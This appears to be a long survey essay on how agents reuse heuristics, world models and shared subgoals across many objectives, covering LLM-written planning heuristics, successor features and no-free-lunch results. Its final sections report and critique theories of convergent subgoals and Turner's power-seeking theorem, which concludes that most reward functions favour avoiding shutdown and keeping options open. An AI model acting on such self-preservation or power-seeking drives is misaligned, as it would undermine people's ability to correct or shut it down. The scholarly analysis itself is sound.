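Comparisons are fairer in planning research, because every method can be tested on the same problems. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had five language models each write 25 candidate heuristics, as short Python programs, for each of eight planning domains. The researchers tried the candidates on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most for each model and domain. Using the heuristics from DeepSeek R1, the best of the five models, a planner solved 373 of 720 new tasks. The same planner solved 243 with FF's heuristic, which ignores the facts that actions make false.

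The gains varied by domain. DeepSeek R1's specialized heuristics solved 66 blocks-world tasks, compared with 24 for FF, a general method. But they gave worse guidance than FF on Floortile, where they solved only 4 tasks to FF's 10.

These heuristics sometimes overestimate the distance to the goal, so a search that relies on them can miss the shortest plan. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each heuristic together with a proof that it never overestimates, and a computer then checked the proof. For an elevator domain, the agent's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor, other than the current one, that the elevator still has to visit. Suppose the elevator is empty at floor 3 and two people on floor 1 want to go to floor 5. The heuristic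 counts four actions for the passengers and two for the floors, and the resulting estimate of six is exactly right. No action can lower the estimate by more than one, and the estimate is zero when everyone has arrived, so it can never exceed the number of actions remaining.

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models write and repeatedly revise a single heuristic for use in every domain. They scored it on ten domains and tested it on eight others. The table compares the three projects with the best general heuristics or planners that people had designed.

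| Project | What the models wrote | Tasks solved | Best general competitor | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | One heuristic per domain | 373 of 720 | 324 | $0.77 per domain |
| Gestrin and Seipp | One heuristic for all domains | 368 of 720 | 352 | $16–33 per run |
| Pereira and colleagues, competition domains | One heuristic and proof per domain | 281 of 900 | 221 | $17.30 per domain |
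| Pereira and colleagues, new domains | One heuristic and proof per domain | 67 of 270 | 51 | $17.30 per domain |

Gestrin and Seipp's lead is the least certain, because they ran the process 18 times and chose this heuristic for its results on the test tasks. The heuristic is also a variant of FF, which the models had evidently memorised. The larger gains came from specialising in a domain, even though Corrêa and colleagues used a slow Python planner and their competitors used much faster code.

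A heuristic written for one domain still covers many goals. The elevator heuristic takes the passengers' destinations as input, so it still works when they want to go somewhere else. It would need rewriting only for a different kind of goal, such as finishing with the elevator at a particular floor. LeanPlan checks whether a new task meets the assumptions behind the heuristic's proof and doesn't use the heuristic if it fails the check, as 3 of 1,170 test tasks did. An agent built this way would need a new heuristic when the form of its goal changed, not just the details.

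### When a new specialist pays for itself

If building a specialist costs *T*, and each use costs *g* with the general method and *s* with the specialist, it breaks even after

$$n = \frac{T}{g - s}$$

uses. The coding agent of Pereira and colleagues took 70 minutes per domain on average. Their general competitor, the planner Scorpion, spends up to ten seconds preparing for each task, while the written heuristics need little preparation. If those ten seconds were the only saving, a heuristic would pay back its 70 minutes after about 420 tasks. If it saved the full five minutes that each planner had for a task, it would break even after 14. In money, the heuristics for all 13 domains cost about $225 and solved 76 more tasks than Scorpion, which is about $3 for each additional task. Later tasks in the same domains require no more work from the language model.

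The calculation leaves out the work of setting up the scoring. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's user typically supplies the program that scores its attempts. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They spent some of that time working out what they wanted, which an agent with a definite objective wouldn't have to do. They spent the rest making the score a useful guide for the search, and an agent might have to repeat that work for each new objective.

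Scoring also has to be fast. If each of FunSearch's million attempts took one second to score, its usual 150 processors could score them all in under two hours. If each attempt needed a week-long laboratory experiment, running a million in sequence would take about 19,000 years. Training a specialist is therefore much easier for objectives that a computer can evaluate than for ones that depend on slow events in the world.

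### Goals that an agent can attempt only once

A specialist that will be used only once is worth building only if building it takes less computation than it saves. This is more common than it sounds, because one use can involve a huge number of smaller ones. When AlphaZero spends a minute choosing a chess move, for example, it evaluates about 4.8 million positions. Similarly, an agent whose only goal was to make paperclips forever could spread the computation used for training over everything it did afterwards.

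The bigger difficulty is that the agent can't learn from failed attempts at the real task. It can practise in an accurate simulator, if it has one, or on smaller problems of the same kind. In the blocks world, Corrêa and colleagues selected heuristics using problems with at most 29 blocks and tested them on problems with up to 488. A proof can also cover cases that nobody has tried. LeanPlan's proofs apply to tasks of any size that meet their assumptions, but they guarantee only that the heuristic never overestimates, not that it is informative or that the formal description of the task matches reality.

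If the agent can't simulate the task and has never seen anything like it, this approach helps little, and the agent must rely on general planning and what it already knows. Gestrin and Seipp similarly suggest having a language model plan directly for one-off tasks if formal guarantees are less important.

### Whether finding a good search is as hard as searching

A procedure that builds specialists is itself a search, so the no-free-lunch theorems seem to apply to it. Adding another procedure to improve the first one doesn't solve the problem, because the new procedure is also a search.

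In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) illustrates the problem with two scientists who have the same set of learning algorithms. Both test the algorithms on data that they held back from training. The first scientist then uses the algorithm that did best, a practice called cross-validation, and the second uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first on new cases. A method's past success therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work well again, unless one assumes something about how the problems relate to the available methods. Wolpert points out that nobody disputes the assumption behind cross-validation, even though nobody has managed to state it mathematically, and he doesn't recommend the second scientist's approach.

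Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that choosing the rule with the fewest errors on known cases is provably better than choosing the one with the most, if the set of rules is simple enough and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The numbers from Corrêa and colleagues show how strong this kind of guarantee can be. They tried 25 candidates on 99 training tasks in each domain. If those tasks were a random sample of the tasks to come, a standard statistical bound would put the chance that any candidate's measured success rate was off by more than 20 percentage points at no more than

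$$2 \times 25 \times e^{-2 \times 99 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.02$$

The real test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, so the guarantee didn't apply, but most of the chosen heuristics worked well anyway.

Wolpert objects that such guarantees take the problem as fixed and average over the training data that might have come up, whereas a learner has its data and doesn't know the problem. To infer the problem from the data, it needs an assumption about which problems are likely. Wolpert is right, but the assumption can be as modest as expecting future tasks to resemble current ones.

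Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, make a stronger claim, that finding a good search is at least as hard as the original search. They represent a search as a list of probabilities, one for each option, of finding that option. They then suppose that someone picks a search at random, with all such lists equally likely. If there are *K* options, the chance of picking a search that finds a particular target with probability *q* or more is

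$$(1-q)^{K-1}$$

The 20-switch board has 1,048,576 settings, so a random guess has about a one in a million chance of hitting the target. The chance of picking a search that is 21 times as likely to succeed as that guess is about one in 1.3 billion, and the chance of picking one that succeeds half the time is one in 2^1,048,575. By this measure, looking for a good search is an impractical way to find the setting.

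*The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves the milder result that at most one in 2^*b* possible search strategies gains *b* bits over random guessing. For example, at most one in 1,024 makes success 1,024 times as likely. The paper states that this assumes the strategy is chosen without knowledge of the problem.

This result, Dembski and Marks's result and Wolpert's average all give possibilities with no structure the same weight as any others. A typical search in Dembski and Marks's calculation is a list of a million unrelated probabilities, which no engineer or language model would propose. An agent that can read its objective also has information about the target, so it doesn't have to choose a search at random.

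The regress shows that the information needed for an efficient search has to come from somewhere, but the agent doesn't have to gather all of it again for each objective. A language model needs a great deal of computation to learn about code and planning, but that knowledge can then help with thousands of objectives nobody had in mind during training.

The results of Pereira and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. Their three new domains were not public before the experiments, so the language model couldn't have learned about them from public training data. In these domains, its heuristics still solved 31% more tasks than Scorpion, compared with 27% more in the ten competition domains. However, all 13 domains used a standard format and familiar kinds of goals, so the results are much weaker evidence about objectives unlike any in the model's training data.

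## World models that serve many objectives

A language model that writes heuristics for new goals can reuse what it knows about code and planning. Any agent that acts in an environment can reuse something more basic, its world model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model may include knowledge of how an environment is structured, how its state changes and what effects actions have. None of this depends on the goal. On the 15-square grid, the map stayed correct when the points moved to the other exit, so an agent could have learned the map before anyone chose a goal.

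An agent could therefore explore first and receive its goal later. But preparing for every possible goal might take much more exploration than preparing for one.

### Exploring without a goal

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much more. They divide the agent's work into two phases. In the first, the agent acts in an unfamiliar environment over episodes of *H* steps each and records what happens, but receives no rewards. In the second, it can no longer act and is given a reward function, which may assign any score from 0 to 1 to each action in each state. It must then use its records to compute a nearly optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions.

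The method creates practice goals for the first phase. For each state, it assigns 1 point for reaching that state and nothing for everything else, then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records the results, which it uses to estimate the probability of each next state after each action. Given a real goal, a standard planner computes a policy from these estimates. The method can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, because they have almost no effect on the total score.

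The table shows how the number of episodes grows with the number of states *S*, the number of actions *A*, and the permitted shortfall ε from the best possible score. It leaves out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Learn a good policy for one known goal | *SAH*² / ε² |
| Prepare for any goal, using Jin and colleagues' method | *S*²*AH*⁵ / ε² |
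| Prepare for any goal, minimum for every method in the worst case | *S*²*AH*² / ε² |

Preparing for every goal therefore takes about *S* times as much experience as learning to achieve one, apart from the dependence on *H*. In an environment with 1,000 states, that is roughly 1,000 times as much. But the agent can reuse the same records for any number of goals, so this approach needs less experience overall once there are more than about 1,000 goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later improved the dependence on *H*, but the experience required still grew with the square of *S*.

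A rough explanation for the extra factor is that one action can have many possible results. An agent with a known goal needs only one number for each action, the average value of what follows, while an agent that must be ready for any goal needs the probability of every possible next state, which can be *S* numbers. The overhead is much smaller when each action always has the same result. On the grid, trying each of the 44 moves once completes the map, and an agent with a single goal might have to try most of them anyway.

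### Environments with too many states to visit

A factor of *S* may be tolerable when *S* is 1,000, but *S* usually grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. The 20-switch board has 1,048,576 states, so *S*² is about 1.1 trillion. With 60 switches, *S*² is about 10^36, and no agent could visit each state even once.

An agent can avoid this problem by assuming more about how its environment works. If it assumes that each action affects only one switch and works the same way regardless of the other switches' positions, it can learn everything about the 20-switch board from 20 flips. A table of what each flip does in each state would have about 21 million entries. The descriptions that planning programs use are compact because they rely on the same kind of assumptions. These assumptions concern the environment, so the agent can still accept any goal.

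However, an agent that knows what every flip does still has to find a good setting. Jin and colleagues count only the agent's experience, not the computation needed to rerun its planner for each new reward function. One of the planners they suggest, value iteration, repeatedly calculates a value for every state, which is quick for 1,000 states but infeasible for the 10^18 states of a 60-switch board.

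### Predictions that work with different goals

An agent can also do some of the planning in advance. Suppose a list of features φ(*s*) describes each state *s*, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w$$

The weights *w* describe the goal. For a policy π, the agent learns its successor features, which are the total amounts of each feature that it should expect to encounter from now on. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the formula

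$$\psi^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

where γ is again the discount factor for delay. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of the expected totals:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \psi^{\pi}(s) \cdot w$$

The first factor depends on the environment and the policy, and the second depends only on the goal. When the goal changes, the agent can evaluate the old policy by multiplying the same predictions by new weights.

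On the grid, suppose the features are reaching the west exit, reaching the east exit, and taking a step. The agent is in column 4 of the middle row and has stored one policy for each exit. Each step subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting.

| Policy | West exit | East exit | Steps | Value if the west exit earns 10 | Value if the east exit earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the west exit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
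| Go to the east exit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Unlike the agent with only a value function for the west exit, which walked the wrong way, this agent can switch policies immediately when the 10 points move to the east exit. It can also handle goals it has never practised. If the west exit earns 10 points and the east exit earns 7, the west policy is worth 6 and the east policy is worth 5, so the agent goes west. If the east exit earns 9 instead, the east policy is worth 7, so the agent goes east.

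*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how to combine stored policies. At each step, the agent estimates the value of taking each action and then following each stored policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates are accurate, it does at least as well as the best stored policy. The paper also proves that the agent should do well on a new goal if it has already learned a policy for a similar one.

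No choice of weights can express the goal of standing on the middle square of the bottom row, because no feature represents that square. Even if one did, neither stored policy would take the agent there and keep it there. The agent could add a feature for every square and a policy for every destination, but it would then be storing a separate skill for each goal again.

### Learning features for all goals at once

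Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a method for learning the features and the policies together, without any rewards. It learns two functions, *F* and *B*, that each produce a list of *d* numbers. Let *M*(*s*, *a*, *x*) be the expected number of times, discounted for delay, that the agent will be in situation *x* after taking action *a* in state *s* (a situation here is a state together with the action taken in it). Training makes *F* · *B* as close as possible to *M*. For a reward *r*, the value of action *a* is then

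$$\sum_{x} M(s,a,x)\, r(x) \;\approx\; F(s,a,z) \cdot \sum_{x} B(x)\, r(x) \;=\; F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

The list *z* summarises the goal and is the sum of *B*(*x*)*r*(*x*) over all situations. *F* also takes *z* as an input because the agent's later actions depend on the goal. When the agent receives a reward function, it calculates *z* once and then always takes the action with the highest value, without having to plan.

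If *F* and *B* are exact, this agent acts optimally for every reward. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that *F* and *B* can be exact only if *d* is at least the number of situations, which is 44 on the grid and about 21 million on the 20-switch board. With any smaller *d*, the agent's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

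A version with *d* = 1 shows how this happens. Suppose *B* is the agent's column, numbered −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 from west to east. A prize of 10 at the west exit gives *z* = −20, and a prize of 10 at the east exit gives *z* = 20, so the agent can tell these goals apart. A prize in the middle column gives *z* = 0. Equal prizes at both exits also give *z* = 0, because their contributions cancel. The agent therefore behaves the same way for both of these goals, as if neither offered any reward.

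Adding features reduces such confusions but can't eliminate them while *d* is smaller than the number of situations. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, around 100 numbers were enough for navigation, although the agents tended to blur the exact location of a reward.

Training can fail too. *F* depends on the policies, and the policies depend on *F*, so the usual proof that learning converges to the right answer doesn't apply. Zheng and colleagues tested the method in an environment with only three states and three actions, and its predictions still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. They proposed a simpler version that learns predictions for one fixed policy and then improves that policy once for each goal. Its training converged, but the resulting policy can be poor when the best one requires several rounds of improvement.

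### The best features depend on the expected goals

If *d* is limited, someone has to decide which goals the agent may confuse. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that the best choice depends on which goals are likely. It compares two extreme cases with a single feature, in an environment where the agent can reach any state and stay there.

In the first case, each goal is to reach a particular state. A feature that gives each state a different number is enough, because the resulting *z* identifies the target. In the second case, every state has its own random score. The best single feature takes account of only two states, and the agent goes to whichever has the higher score.

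On the grid, if the 15 scores are independent and normally distributed around 0, this second strategy scores an average of 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, about a third of the average best score of 1.74. But if the goal is to reach one of the other 13 squares, the feature gives no information about which one. Ollivier recommends that designers who don't know what goals to expect train features on a mixture of different kinds of goals, though he says it is unclear how much this helps.

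*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) appears to reach the opposite result. It finds that the same features are best for reaching random states and for random rewards, whether those rewards are at every state or only at a few scattered ones. But it assumes a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy, so the agent changes its behaviour only slightly for each goal. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that must behave very differently for different goals. Even under this assumption, the best features depend on how much the agent cares about the distant future. A patient agent needs features that show large-scale differences in reward, while a very impatient one needs features that distinguish the rewards of immediately available actions.

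Features that suit one family of goals can leave an agent worse prepared for others, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. But some assumptions about goals are fairly safe. Touati and Ollivier note that goals often depend on only part of the state, such as the player's position in a video game. If *B* is trained on position alone, the agent has much less to learn and can still handle any reward that depends only on position, including very irregular ones.

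Another approach is to practise a set of skills that are as different from one another as possible and use the best one when a goal arrives. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies a common version, which tries to make each skill easy to identify from the states the agent visits. It proves that, except in special cases, this method produces at most *S* distinct skills in an environment with *S* states and *A* actions. As many as *A*^*S* policies can each be best for some goal. With 15 states and four actions, that is at most 15 skills for up to about a billion policies.

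A fixed set of skills can't cover every goal, but it can still be a useful starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues also proved that averaging over the skills gives the best preparation for the worst possible goal, if the agent can then adapt in an idealised way. They consider this adaptation somewhat unrealistic because it ignores how the agent would collect the data it needs.

### Tests of agents given new goals

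Researchers call an agent "zero-shot" if it can pursue a new goal immediately. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes further training and planning with a world model, so tests of these agents measure only what they prepared in advance. An early study, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), found that agents using *F* and *B* achieved 85% of the performance of agents trained specifically on each reward. This is a modest loss for being able to switch goals immediately, though the tasks were simulated and the agents had good recorded experience to learn from.

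Newer results vary much more. Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods in ten simulated domains, with four or five tasks in each. The table shows the average scores of four methods in four of the domains. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | ICVF | HILP | *F* and *B* | Zheng and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Four-legged robot | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
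| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

No method was best in every domain. ICVF and HILP learn how far each state is from possible target states, which probably helped in the last two domains, where the agent's task is to reach a target. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method struggled there because the only reward is for reaching the target, so *z* contains information about just one state. This fits Ollivier's argument that the best features depend on the expected goals, although the methods also differ in other ways.

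An agent can also do well on one goal and fail completely on another that differs only in location. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports eight sets of results for one simulated maze, with scores from 557 to 943 for reaching the top left corner and 0 in every set for the bottom right. Poor features could cause such a failure, as could recorded experience that rarely includes that corner. An agent allowed to explore or plan after receiving its goal might recover from either problem. Zheng and colleagues found that their agents' initial policies were an efficient starting point for further training, so the preparation can be worthwhile even when it isn't enough by itself.

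### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model, even if it goes straight from a goal to an action. Anyone who could observe how the agent responds to different goals could work out the probability of each result of each action.

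The proof makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of what follows from each action don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of an optimal agent.

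Goals can also offer alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer, and the agent's choices between them reveal what it knows. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent pulls one of two levers and then presses the button 100 times. It succeeds if it pulled the left lever and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pulled the right lever and the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent pulls the right lever when *k* is low and the left lever when *k* is high. If it switches at around *k* = 70, the door must open about 70% of the time.

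If the true probability of a result is *P*, the estimate that such choices provide is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of 50%, an agent with *n* = 50 and δ = 0.1 must contain an estimate within about 11 percentage points of the true value. With *n* = 1,000, the error is at most about 2 points. Even if δ is 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one, the error for *n* = 1,000 is at most about 7 points. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the estimate of the agent with *n* = 50 could be off by 2 points, which is more than the probability itself.

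Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. They only need to identify the best action, so they can choose perfectly without having any information about the exact probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that violated the last assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state.

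This strongly supports treating the world model as a shared part of any general agent. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, so an agent that learned to achieve those would already have enough information, in principle, to work out how to achieve any other goal in the same environment. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this information in a separate module or uses it to plan. A network could meet the theorem's conditions without any part that an engineer could detach and connect to a new objective.

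### Why a good model does not make planning cheap

The theorem places no limit on how long the agent takes to decide. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate world model, and possibly much harder.

An agent with an accurate model still has to decide which plans to consider. Planning is PSPACE-complete even with a perfect model. For the hash objective, no known method beats guessing, even if the agent can predict every result.

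Learned models are also imperfect, and their errors accumulate over long plans. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all of a 100-step plan correctly only 37% of the time. Comparing more plans can make this worse, because the planner is likely to choose one whose results the model overestimates. Touati and Ollivier cite the difficulty of predicting long sequences accurately as one reason for learning *F* and *B* instead.

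Planning can take far more computation than the model itself. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and specify the exact result of every move, but AlphaZero still needed tens of millions of practice games to learn which moves were worth considering.

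## Subgoals that serve many objectives

Very different goals often require the same intermediate steps. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to make a film both need money, premises and electricity. An agent that has already worked out how to get these things has fewer plans to consider when it starts on a new goal that needs them.

### Means that many goals share

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into a list of five aims that would help with a wide range of final goals:

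- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal.
- Keeping its present final goals, because its future self will then pursue them too.
- Cognitive enhancement, because it leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
- Resources, because almost any physical project uses them.

Aims like these are called convergent subgoals. Bostrom used them to predict how an agent might behave when nobody knows its final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this reasoning with a traveller who finds a structure of metal pipes and high-voltage cables on a distant planet. The traveller can guess that intelligent beings built it for some purpose without knowing whether they were making cars or computers.

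Bostrom points out that the list has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

One aim on the list, keeping the same goals, doesn't make it easier for an agent to find a plan, and a planner with a replaceable objective has to let its goal change. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The other four aims are more relevant here, because an agent can work out how to achieve them once and use the solution for many goals.

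### Heuristics that come from the environment

Wentworth, who used relaxation to defend general-purpose search, also claimed that good heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with very little free time can plan almost anything, from a workout to a vacation, by first looking for a gap in their calendar. This works because their time is scarce whatever the goal, so the heuristic is much less useful to someone with plenty of time. Money, the law and the laws of physics also constrain nearly everything a person does, and Wentworth expected the same few constraints to be the bottleneck for many goals.

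He distinguished these heuristics from stored solutions, which mostly save a search from repeating work rather than steer it. A general search can produce such solutions by calling itself on smaller problems. For example, to plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first find a route to Sacramento, then reuse that route for later trips through Sacramento.

The claim is most plausible for goals that compete for scarce resources, as most practical goals do. It fails on the switchboard, where nothing is scarce because every flip is always available. Keeping flips that raise the score works perfectly on the counting objective but usually fails on the trap objective, although the board is the same. Some heuristics also have to be partly recalculated for each goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is useful for most journeys, but the agent has to measure it from each new destination.

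### Whether general intelligence depends on shared subtasks

*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense if real problems had no subtasks in common, because every goal would need its own algorithm. The essay starts from the no-free-lunch theorems and points out that even correct arithmetic is useful only because real situations reward correct answers far more often than incorrect ones.

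In the essay, these subgoals include widely useful algorithms, such as matrix multiplication, and aims like gaining resources. The essay also notes that an agent can't simply "acquire resources", because doing so requires many supporting skills. This strengthens the case for reuse, since the shared part of a plan may be hard to work out.

One commenter objected that general intelligence depends on the world's simplicity rather than on shared subgoals. The commenter argued that winning at Go and factoring large numbers share no subgoals, but an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would still do better at both than one that doesn't. The author replied that the best methods for the two tasks are almost entirely different, as the essay's theory predicts, and that the tasks do share a need for computing power.

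The author has the better case on efficiency. Everitt and colleagues showed that favouring simple objectives doesn't by itself make search efficient. But saying that shared subtasks make generality "possible" is too strong, because a system could be good at both Go and factoring by containing two unrelated specialists. Shared subtasks explain how an agent can be general with fewer resources than a separate specialist for every goal would need.

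### A plan with nine shared steps

To estimate how much search an agent can avoid, suppose that every plan has 12 steps with three options at each. There are then 3^12 = 531,441 possible plans, and only one achieves a given goal. The first nine steps of the successful plan are the same for every goal and produce a working factory. The last three determine what the factory makes.

If the agent can recognise a working factory, it can solve the first nine steps separately in at most 3^9 = 19,683 trials. Each goal then has only 3^3 = 27 variants left to try. The table shows the maximum number of trials for different numbers of goals.

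| Goals | Searching whole plans | Solving both parts separately for each goal | Solving the first part once and storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 531,441 | 19,710 | 19,710 |
| 10 | 5,314,410 | 197,100 | 19,953 |
| 100 | 53,144,100 | 1,971,000 | 22,383 |
| 1,000 | 531,441,000 | 19,710,000 | 46,683 |

Dividing the plan reduces the work by a factor of about 27, even for a single goal. Storing the first part reduces the work for 100 goals by a further factor of 88, though it saves nothing on the first goal.

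More generally, if a plan has *L* steps with *b* options each, and *c* of the steps are already solved, the number of variants left is

$$b^{\,L-c}$$

The nine stored steps always reduce the number of variants by a factor of 19,683. A 40-step plan still has about 618 trillion variants left for every new goal.

The example also assumes that the same factory suits every goal. If a factory designed for furniture is a poor place to make paperclips, the agent has to accept a worse result or redo some of the nine steps. Some goals don't need the shared steps. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its technology would delay the delivery.

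### Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem about what different goals have in common. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which earns as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

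$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from *s* onward, γ is again the discount factor, and 𝔼 averages over a range of reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for *s*, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. A state therefore has high power if an optimal agent there could do well at many goals.

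The theorem requires a kind of symmetry. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to room L, where it must stay forever, or right to a hall, from which it can enter room R1 or room R2 and stay there forever. Swapping the labels L and R1 turns the future available on the left into one available on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of everything on the left, plus R2.

Here, an action is optimal for "most reward functions" if it passes a test based on shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. Whichever reward function we start with, the action must be optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. For example, if the rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and only the long-run average matters, there are six ways to assign the rewards. Going right is best in four of them, and going left is best only in the two where L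 has the 3.

The imbalance grows with the number of options. If one final state represents being shut down, 999 others are available, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in only one in 1,000 shuffles. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

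The no-free-lunch theorems also weight every shuffle of an objective equally. So a set of goals can share a useful first move even if no black-box search does better than guessing on that set. In the example, going right is useful because going left is irreversible, which is a fact about the environment. This supports part of Wentworth's claim.

The theorem has important limits. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in an environment can break the symmetry, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, and a few very high rewards can raise it.

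The theorem also doesn't show that shared subgoals save computation, because an agent with an optimal policy has already solved its search problem. In an online discussion, Turner (posting as TurnTrout) agreed with a more relevant claim, that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. Such an agent often can't tell whether a position will lead to its goal, but it may be able to estimate how many options the position leaves open. It can use the same estimate for many goals.

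### Objections about danger and objections about efficiency

Most criticism of convergent subgoals is aimed at their use in arguments that AI is dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that power could help with many goals even if few agents seek it, and that agents could seek some power without trying to take control from humanity. He says more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

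This is a reasonable objection to the argument for danger, but it doesn't affect efficiency. If money helps with many goals, a planner benefits from knowing how to earn it, whether or not it would ever rob a bank. Two objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) don't affect efficiency either. The first is that the theorems leave out designers' influence on an AI's goals, and the second is that they assume an agent could be clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to respond to the reasons against doing so. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also focuses on danger, and argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal.

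One of Thorstad's objections matters for efficiency. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that either designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would treat its states as nearly equivalent, in which case we can't predict much about what they will do by counting states.

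A planner with a short horizon that moved toward the largest number of reachable states would enter Dreamland and be stuck there, whatever its goal was. A useful estimate of power has to count only differences that matter to the goals the agent is likely to have. For example, 20 switches that control the brightness of a room have 1,048,576 settings but only 21 useful outcomes.

Gallow's main argument also depends on which goals one counts. He assumes a superintelligent agent has random desires, meaning that the value it gives to each complete way the world could go, including its own choices, is unrelated to the value it gives to any other. He finds that such an agent is biased toward leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. In one of his examples,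 the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. It will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices.

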